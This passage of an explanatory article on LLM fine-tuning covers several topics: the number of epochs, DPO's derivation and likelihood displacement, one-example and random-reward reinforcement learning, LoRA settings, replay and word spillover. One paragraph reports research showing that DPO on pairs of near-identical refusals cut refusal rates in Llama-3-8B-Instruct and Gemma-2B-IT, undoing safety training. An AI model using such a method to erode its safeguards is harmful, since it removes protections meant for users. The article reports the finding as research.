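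Repeating the same examples eventually stops helping and can reduce accuracy. With the number of steps still fixed, average accuracy for Qwen3-4B peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128. Qwen3-8B peaked at 38% after 16 epochs and fell to 30%, while Olmo3-7B levelled off without a clear decline. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every token of the training examples correctly, because further epochs brought little or no gain.

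Their experiments also show that new examples can still help once the model has had enough repetition. They trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on solutions from Qwen3-8B. Raising the number of solutions from 400 to 1,600 increased its average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%, although it also quadrupled the number of training steps. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase had almost no effect.

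Repeating examples is better when a model can't yet reliably produce the form of the answer, as with long reasoning, or when good demonstrations are scarce. The share of answers the model finishes is a useful guide here. Fresh examples are better when the model already gives well-formed answers and needs to handle more varied inputs, and two epochs is then a reasonable starting point. Extra passes also weakened general instruction-following in about half of O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge's runs. In both situations, scoring complete answers to held-out problems is a safer way to choose the number of epochs than measuring held-out loss.

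### How the numbers compare with human learning

People seem to learn new skills from far fewer examples than language models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. He considers the objection that pretraining makes up for evolution, which prepared the human brain over billions of years.

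Patel argues that even if that explains why pretraining needs so much data, it doesn't explain why each further skill does too. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers. During reinforcement learning, the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, where a student might practise a problem once or twice.

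The opposing view is that most of the gap comes from prior knowledge and size. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years watching how objects move. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested the value of such knowledge by disguising the familiar objects in a simple video game. People then took over 20 minutes to finish it, up from under 2. A well-trained language model also has a lot of prior knowledge, and it can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt. Larger models generally need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, perhaps ten or more times the number of parameters in the largest models, though equating a synapse with a parameter is crude.

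Patel replies that size can't explain a gap of this magnitude, and bases this on the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to pretraining runs in 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between N and D, the parameter term is β ÷ α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would therefore need less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 9. Patel puts the figure at roughly 10, far smaller than the factor of thousands or millions between the data models need and the data people need.

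The limit is looser for small models, which developers often train on much more data than this balance recommends. For a model one-eighth the best size for its training computation, the same calculation gives a factor of about 140. Both figures extrapolate the law far beyond the models the researchers measured. The law also describes pretraining loss and does not directly describe what it takes to add one skill to a trained model.

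In fine-tuning experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues fitted curves that put Llama-3-70B at about 53% on the maths test after 100 examples, while Llama-3-8B would need about 2,500 to reach that score. This is more direct evidence that size and prior knowledge matter, but it can't separate their effects, because the larger model also knew more mathematics at the start.

Another of their experiments tested whether learning one skill makes later learning easier. They trained Llama-3-8B on questions that need two facts, and then taught it 100 recent news events. It correctly answered 55% of the questions that combined an event with another fact, compared with 37% for a base model taught only the events. Most of this lead existed before the models learned the events, when they scored 27% and 12%. Training on the events added 28 points for the first model and 25 for the base model. When the researchers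 put the events in the prompt instead, the gains were 44 and 22 points. The earlier training helped the model use facts in the prompt much more than facts stored in its weights.

Other results support Patel. Llama-3-8B could already do some arithmetic, yet ten times as many maths examples raised its accuracy by only about a third. Nearly 10,000 demonstrations raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on CL-bench by 9 points. *LIMO* and *s1* are less useful for this comparison because the model could already do much of what the examples demonstrated.

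None of these studies gave people the same demonstrations as the models, so they can't show how large the gap between people and models is for a further skill. Patel relies mostly on what AI companies buy and cites no controlled fine-tuning experiment. A company may pay for thousands of examples to make a model reliable across a whole profession, even if a few hundred would teach it the basics. A fairer test would be to teach people and a pretrained model the same invented procedure, and count how many worked examples each needed to reach the same accuracy on new problems.

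## Training on preferences and rewards

Judging an answer is often less work than writing a good one. A person can pick the better of two answers, or a program can check a final number against a key. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning train on such judgements, often of the model's own answers. This raises the question of whether these methods can teach a model anything new or only make some of its existing answers more common.

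### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used way to train on pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an objective that developers already used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π the model in training, and π_ref the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training. The objective is to maximise

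average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is reliable. The derivation has four steps:

1. Find the best possible model. Define π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). A KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best model is π*.
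2. Solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it covers every possible answer.
3. Bring in the preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, puts the chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Both answers have the same Z, so it cancels.
4. Replace π* with the model in training, and make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

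The loss for one pair, with y₁ preferred, is therefore

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)])

Training needs only the two models' probabilities for the two answers. It needs no separate reward model and no new samples.

### Why the ideal solution only reweights

The best model in step 1 multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. If an answer has a reference probability of 0.001 and an r/β of 5, and every other answer has a reward of zero, its weight is 0.001 × exp(5) ≈ 0.148, against 0.999 for all the others together. Its new probability is 0.148 ÷ 1.147, or about 13%.

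| Reference probability | After training, reward/β = 5 | After training, reward/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 13% | 96% |
| 0.000001 | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a long answer in an unfamiliar form can be so small that it is effectively zero.

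Real training can depart from this ideal in two ways. First, the derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately. A real model uses the same weights for all its answers, so making one answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely, including answers to questions outside the training set. This can also spread mistakes. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that during supervised fine-tuning the right answer to one training question also became more likely as an answer to other questions. They suggest that this causes some hallucinations.

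Second, the pairs may contain answers that the model would not write. Rafailov and colleagues' procedure samples both answers from the reference model, but many public datasets contain text by people or other models. Raising the probability of a preferred answer then works much like supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration, and it can teach the model unfamiliar text. For such datasets, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, so that the reference model assigns those answers a reasonable probability.

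### How many pairs, and how many demonstrations first

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested ways to divide a fixed number of examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. They did more than 1,000 runs with models below 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 100 to 20,000 examples on each of four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. They trained with LoRA for two epochs on the demonstrations, then two on the pairs.

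With fewer than 1,000 examples, training only on demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best results came from making a growing share of them preference pairs. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. But on maths, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

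Pairs can also be cheaper. GPT-4o produced the maths data at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per pair, so the set of 5,000 cost about $7 and the set of 20,000 about $40. For human work, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference judgement, so pairs may save little or nothing there. Under most of the prices they simulated, it was still worth spending most of the budget on pairs after some initial demonstrations.

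Applying DPO directly to the base models, without any demonstrations, worked badly. The smaller models improved little or not at all. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at maths. The researchers read 50 of its maths answers and found that the base model often gave just a word or a phrase, even when told to reason in steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it reasoned in steps more often but still didn't follow the required format.

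Replacing up to a tenth of the preference pairs with demonstrations, and training on those first, raised accuracy on analytical tests such as grade-school maths by 15% to 20%. The formula for the best model would predict this, because even a large reward leaves worked solutions rare if the base model almost never writes them. A few hundred demonstrations make such solutions more likely, and the pairs can then help the model choose between good and bad ones. Raghavendra also notes that each preference example gives a weaker signal than a demonstration, so it makes little sense to use pairs to teach a format.

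The useful number of pairs also depends on which ones the developer picks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated the value of each pair by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on held-out pairs. They divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by estimated value for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. Training on the middle third worked best. Training on the lowest third made the models worse at ranking new pairs, and training on the highest third led to overfitting.

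A preference pair that helped one model could harm another, so the same filtered dataset won't suit every model. Scoring the pairs for Llama-3.2-1B took ten hours, but Zhang and colleagues found an approximation that took five minutes. Across several model families and tests, training on the 50% to 64% of pairs that the approximation selected raised the average win rate by 13.6% compared with using all of them.

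The choice of reference model also matters, because it affects how much weight each pair gets. At the start of DPO, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has the same weight. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the pairs once, then started again from the original model with the trained one as the reference. This gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned well. With Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, it improved scores on two tests of general instruction-following by about 2.5 percentage points on average. It required a second training run but no new data.

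### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change relative to each other. If β is 0.1, and the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 5 while that of the rejected one falls by 5, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. It drops by the same amount if the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 10 and that of the rejected one falls by 20. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the model less likely to give the preferred answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

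They produced it with a single prompt, a question about whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. They ran a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred token, then ran DPO. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts, shown with the lowest point reached during training.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with another meaning that gained |
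|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |

In the first row, the probability moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, where the two tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability moved to words with a different or opposite meaning.

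This happens because a model scores each token by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector, and a DPO step moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, the first of which is higher for more negative words: (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the direction is (−1, 1). Adding this to the state changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. "No" gains relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. The example leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves.

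For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. With S₁ as the sum of the model's internal states over the preferred answer and S₂ as the sum over the rejected one,

score = S₁ · S₂ − |S₁|²

In tests on groups of 512 pairs from a public dataset, a higher score predicted a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability in every model. In the groups with the lowest scores, the preferred answers became more likely. The number of characters that differ between the two answers predicted almost nothing about these changes.

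Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request in a set, marked refusals as better, and trained it with DPO. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training mostly made one refusal less likely in favour of a very similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate instead.

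Ren and Sutherland identified another cause, the squeezing effect, which arises when training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a gradient step pushes down the third. The step lowers that token's score and raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, so the first token's score rises ten times as much as the second's. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token has lost about half its probability, although the step targeted only the third.

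Ren and Sutherland observed the same pattern in models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained on 5,000 pairs. Both answers in each pair became less likely, as did reworded versions of them, while the most probable tokens quickly became more probable. They suggest this explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes a modified optimiser to reduce it.

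One counterintuitive remedy is to fine-tune on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before running DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model's answers beat those of a model trained the usual way 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four epochs of it. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%.

Ren argues that sampling both answers from the model itself should help for the same reason. But the refusal experiment used such pairs, and the preferred answers still lost probability. Sampling from the model avoids very unlikely rejected answers, but it also tends to produce two nearly identical answers, so developers still need to filter the pairs. Removing the downward push altogether might also weaken generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests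 that this push may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a common method, samples several solutions to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If two of eight are right, the average is 0.25. After dividing by the standard deviation, each right solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the update makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, the rewards provide no signal.

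In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single well-chosen problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

One of the best problems asked for the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of it before training. It answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 58% of 128 attempts. That is correct to one decimal place, although the answer key had 12.8.

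The model trained on only one distinct example but generated many solutions to it. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight solutions to each, for a total of 1,024 solutions, and included eight gradient steps. The best result with the sail problem came after 1,860 training steps, or 1.9 million solutions. The model was already solving the training problem almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising after that. Late in the run, its solutions to the training problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with some correct working, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

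Further runs on the sail problem show how little of the gain depended on the reward:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied output | 63.4% |
| Reward for 929725, a wrong answer the model never gives | 64.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer the model can learn to give | 57.0% |
| Reward for 12.7 | 73.4% |
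| Reward for 12.8, as in the answer key | 74.8% |

Training without any reward produced about 70% of the gain in only 20 steps. Before training, the model sometimes failed to produce an answer. In one case it copied the question and then repeated the word "Highlight". Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to fixing such formatting faults, whether training used one problem or 1,209, but they found that the sail problem brought a clear gain beyond that. They report the best checkpoint on each test, which somewhat inflates the scores.

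Results for other models support this reading. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, rose from 40.8% to only 45.8% on MATH500 with one problem, and to 43.2% with 1,209. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already been trained on long worked solutions, and its average score on six tests rose by 6.9 percentage points with one problem and 10.5 with sixteen. Training on the full set beat training on one problem by a wider margin for this model than for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Adding problems seems to matter more once a model can reliably finish its answers.

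*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the method to other subjects. It reports that training on one carefully chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects worked better than any natural one. However, comparing single problems requires repeated runs, because results can vary even when the problem stays the same. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), five runs of a Llama model on one problem differed by about 10 percentage points on the test.

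### Gains from random rewards

If most of the gain needs no correct answers, random rewards might work too. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the AIME 2025 competition.

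Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping may favour habits that are already strong, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in code.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

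According to the third explanation, stronger models write fewer wrong solutions, so random rewards harm them less. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo-2-7B with newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. They used one checkpoint from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of a curated mixture with more task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of solutions, and the researchers gave the solutions random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each set 16 times, for 500 updates each time.

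| Solutions written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same solutions and rewards, so the difference depends partly on the starting model, not only on the quality of the solutions. Memorised test answers can't explain gains on new problems.

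The average gain of 4.5 points is a better guide to what random rewards achieve than the best runs. Finding the run that reached 80% requires the correct answers, and a developer who had those could simply use them as rewards. Random rewards push the model in a random direction, which occasionally improves it a lot.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The score of a checkpoint from later in the curated stage rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training data contained no maths in either case, so the gain must have come from behaviour that the instruction brought out.

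The same study shows that accuracy before training is a poor guide to what training can achieve. Two OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but when trained with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. A run with random rewards is a useful control when measuring the benefit of reinforcement learning, and the test problems should be newer than the model.

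### What a base model can do with many samples

These results suggest that reinforcement learning often brings out what a model can already do. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing a model before and after training. The trained model did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base model caught up when allowed many. A model that solves a problem in only 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

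The curves can cross. Suppose a test has two problems, which the base model solves 5% and 2% of the time. Training raises the first to 95% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt, the average score rises from 3.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first. Average measures of how varied a model's output is can miss the loss of such rare solutions, so *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proposes tracking how probability moves among the most likely tokens.

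Lucky guesses can inflate the base model's score, as they can when researchers test its knowledge of facts by repeated sampling, so it helps to check the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

Two replies from 2025 argue that reinforcement learning can do more under the right conditions. *ProRL* attributes the earlier results to overly short training, and reports that much longer training on varied tasks let a model solve problems the base model failed even with many attempts. Yuan and colleagues taught a model simple operations, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that combined them. The model learned to combine operations in ways it had not managed before.

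The formula for the ideal solution doesn't rule this out. In Wang and colleagues' runs, β was only 0.001 against a reward of 1, so the penalty hardly restricted how far a rare answer's probability could rise. In practice, though, the model has to write a right answer before a reward can reinforce it. An answer with a probability of one in a million would appear in about 0.1% of training steps with 1,024 samples each.

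Training on easier tasks can get around this limit. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It then solves the whole problem in 0.03% of attempts. If training on two-step problems raises the success rate per step to 80%, the model will solve the five-step problem 33% of the time without having trained on it. Whether that counts as a new skill depends partly on the definition, since the model could already do every step sometimes.

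The 2026 results narrow this dispute but don't settle it. Mao and colleagues' experiments rule out memorised test answers as a complete explanation of the gains from random rewards. They don't show that correct rewards create abilities, because a model that solves each problem in 3.5% of attempts would solve nearly all of them within 256 attempts. The evidence would be stronger if a trained model solved, with valid working, problems that the base model had failed in thousands of attempts and whose answers are almost impossible to guess.

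## Setting the training budget and limiting damage to old knowledge

With the examples ready, a developer still has to choose the learning rate, the number of steps, how many weights to train, and whether to mix in other data. These choices affect how well the model learns the new material and how much of its old knowledge it loses.

### Learning rate and number of steps

LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two on 14 Llama and Qwen models. LoRA's best rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under 100 steps. Short runs need the higher rate because one of LoRA's two matrices starts at zero, so the adapter has little effect until that matrix grows.

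O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge found that the best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001 on Qwen3 and Llama models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The best rate for full fine-tuning was about 0.00003, so the LoRA rate was about 33 times higher instead of 10. But the rates they tried were about three times apart, and the loss changes little near the best one, so neither ratio is precise. Using 0.001 for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning the rate for each run. Those runs used 5,000 examples in batches of 8 to 64. A run with one example per step may need a lower rate, such as the 0.0002 in the recipe for a single fact.

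A learning rate of 0.003 was often too high. In 16 runs at that rate, Llama-3.1-8B predicted held-out examples no better than before training. Gradually lowering the rate during the run helps prevent this. When the researchers kept it constant at 0.003 for Qwen3-8B, the loss ended 1.7 to 5.0 above its lowest point.

Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that raising LoRA's rank didn't help. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap between the two methods was small with batches of 32 and shrank as training continued.

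Training for extra epochs can severely damage a model's general ability to follow instructions. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge measured this with the IFEval test, on which their 8-billion-parameter models had scored 78% before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B scored 73% after two epochs of full fine-tuning on a customer-support task and 34% after eight. LoRA did similar damage. In one additional eight-epoch run, the score was 15% with a constant learning rate and 39% with a falling one, so part of the harm may come from keeping the rate high for too long.

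A limit on epochs means little without the batch size. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) fine-tuned 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens of new data, and could repeat that data up to 64 times before held-out loss began to rise. But each batch held about 4 million tokens, so 64 epochs took only 64 gradient steps, whereas two epochs over 5,000 examples in batches of 16 take about 625.

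### How many weights to train

An adapter can store only so much information. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning examples, using LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank. After that, they learned more slowly but did not stop at a fixed limit.

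A rough calculation shows whether an adapter is large enough. The total loss over the first epoch, measured in bits, is an upper limit on the information needed to memorise the dataset, and is usually about 1 bit per token. For 10,000 demonstrations with 500 answer tokens each, that is about 5 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures. At that rate, the dataset would need 2.5 million weights, about as many as rank-1 LoRA trains when applied to all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning usually involves far fewer exposures, so a wide margin is safer. Rank 16, for example, trains about 42 million weights.

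The choice of LoRA rank often makes little difference. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for one epoch on 5,000 examples and found almost no improvement beyond rank 64. Rank 32 raised the loss by less than 0.003, and rank 8 raised it by 0.006 to 0.010. Across all their models, rank-64 LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

Where the adapter goes can matter more than how many weights it trains. Besides its attention matrices, a transformer has feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Thinking Machines found that adapting only the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, with 250 million trained weights, worked worse than adapting only the feed-forward matrices, with 240 million. Adapting both was no better than adapting the feed-forward matrices alone.

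Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity than supervised fine-tuning. An episode is one attempted answer and its reward, and a simple form of the update it produces is

update = advantage × gradient of log p(answer)

The advantage is the reward compared with the average reward for the same problem. The gradient depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, so only the advantage carries information about which answers are right. If the reward is just right or wrong, the advantage carries at most 1 bit per episode. It carries less when the outcome is predictable, about 0.8 bits if the model succeeds a quarter of the time and none if it always fails. A demonstration of 1,000 tokens can carry about 1,000 bits, though many of those bits describe wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

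Thinking Machines applied this estimate to a run on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. The run could supply at most 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights. As the estimate predicts, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning. The limit applies to methods with this kind of update, such as GRPO, but other reinforcement learning methods could learn more from each episode.

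Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used far smaller adapters. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the two strongest directions in each weight matrix and combines them through fixed random matrices. It trains only the multipliers on those random matrices, and the layers can share them, so a few numbers can adjust the whole network:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

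U, Σ and V describe the two directions, the P matrices are random, and only the v values change.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on competition maths problems and averaged its scores on six maths tests.

| Weights trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 6,272 | 53.8% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training just 13 weights produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. The scores in the first and last rows come from an earlier study, so this comparison is approximate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model reached 91% when the 13 weights were trained with reinforcement learning, but only 83% with supervised fine-tuning. The size of the gain on GSM8K is unclear because the paper gives the original model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another.

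Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far fewer than the 90,000 bits the GSM8K run could have supplied, so the training must have made a very simple change. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. All the tests were in mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained weights to reach the same scores.

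With so few weights, a developer can search for good values without computing gradients. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues tried this on ten models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from four families (*How Low Can You Go*, 2026). Their program tests a set of values on a batch of problems, then uses the results so far to choose the next set. With one to four trained weights, it generally matched or beat GRPO. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the search overtook GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempted solutions on average, compared with 101,000 for GRPO. This comparison scored each model's single most likely answer. At 1 bit each, 2,000 attempts supply at most 2,000 bits.

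Tiny adapters are therefore an option for reinforcement learning on tasks the model can already partly do. For supervised fine-tuning on new facts or varied demonstrations, rank 32 or 64 on all the matrices is safer.

### Mixing in earlier kinds of data

Replay means mixing text similar to the model's earlier training data into fine-tuning. Developers usually do this to reduce forgetting. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, it reduced forgetting and also helped the models learn the new material.

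Kotha and Liang pretrained 150-million-parameter models on general web text, then fine-tuned them on instructions, maths or code. Every model trained on 4 billion tokens in total, so runs with replay had correspondingly less pretraining. They estimated that a model without replay would need 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same held-out loss for instructions, 1.49 times for maths and 1.09 times for code. The web text contained almost no code, and the code runs also tolerated the least replay.

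The gains were smaller but still useful in larger models. After training on demonstrations of web navigation, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose the right action in 32.9% of cases. Adding general instruction examples improved this by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. When Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying general text improved its answers to Basque commonsense questions by up to 2%. They used public text similar to Llama's training data because Meta hasn't released the original.

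If a share ρ of the gradient steps goes to replay, the run needs 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) times as many steps to cover the same new data. For example, replaying general text in a quarter of the steps makes a run a third longer. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay softens the jump in loss at the start of fine-tuning and reduces overfitting to a small dataset, but they haven't confirmed either explanation. Replay helped most when the new material was rare in pretraining. When the model had already seen three-quarters of the code data during pretraining, replay no longer helped it learn code.

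### New words that spill into unrelated answers

Training on a surprising statement can make its key word appear in answers where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested this with 1,320 mostly odd texts, training on one at a time. Each text led up to one of 12 key words, each naming a colour, place, job or food. They inserted each text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples while the model trained on ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also gave vermilion as a colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

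They measured this spillover, which they call priming, with prompts on the same theme that had nothing to do with the text:

priming = average of (word's probability after training ÷ its probability before)

The best predictor of spillover was the probability the model gave the word in its place in the text before training. Words with a probability below about 0.001 tended to spill into other answers, while more probable words showed little spillover. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma 2B and Llama 7B. Because each word appeared in 110 different texts, the result can't simply reflect some words being rarer than others. However, a high priming score doesn't always mean frequent mistakes. A word whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a score of 100, but the model would still produce it only once in a thousand answers.

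When Sun and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS on a text once every 20 batches, the pattern was already clear after three presentations. Spillover may therefore begin before a model can reliably recall the new fact. The pattern was much weaker when they put the text in the prompt instead.

To detect spillover, a developer can check the probability the model assigns to the key word in the text before training on it, then ask the trained model questions of the same kind whose answers should not have changed. For the vermilion text, these would be questions about the colours of other things.

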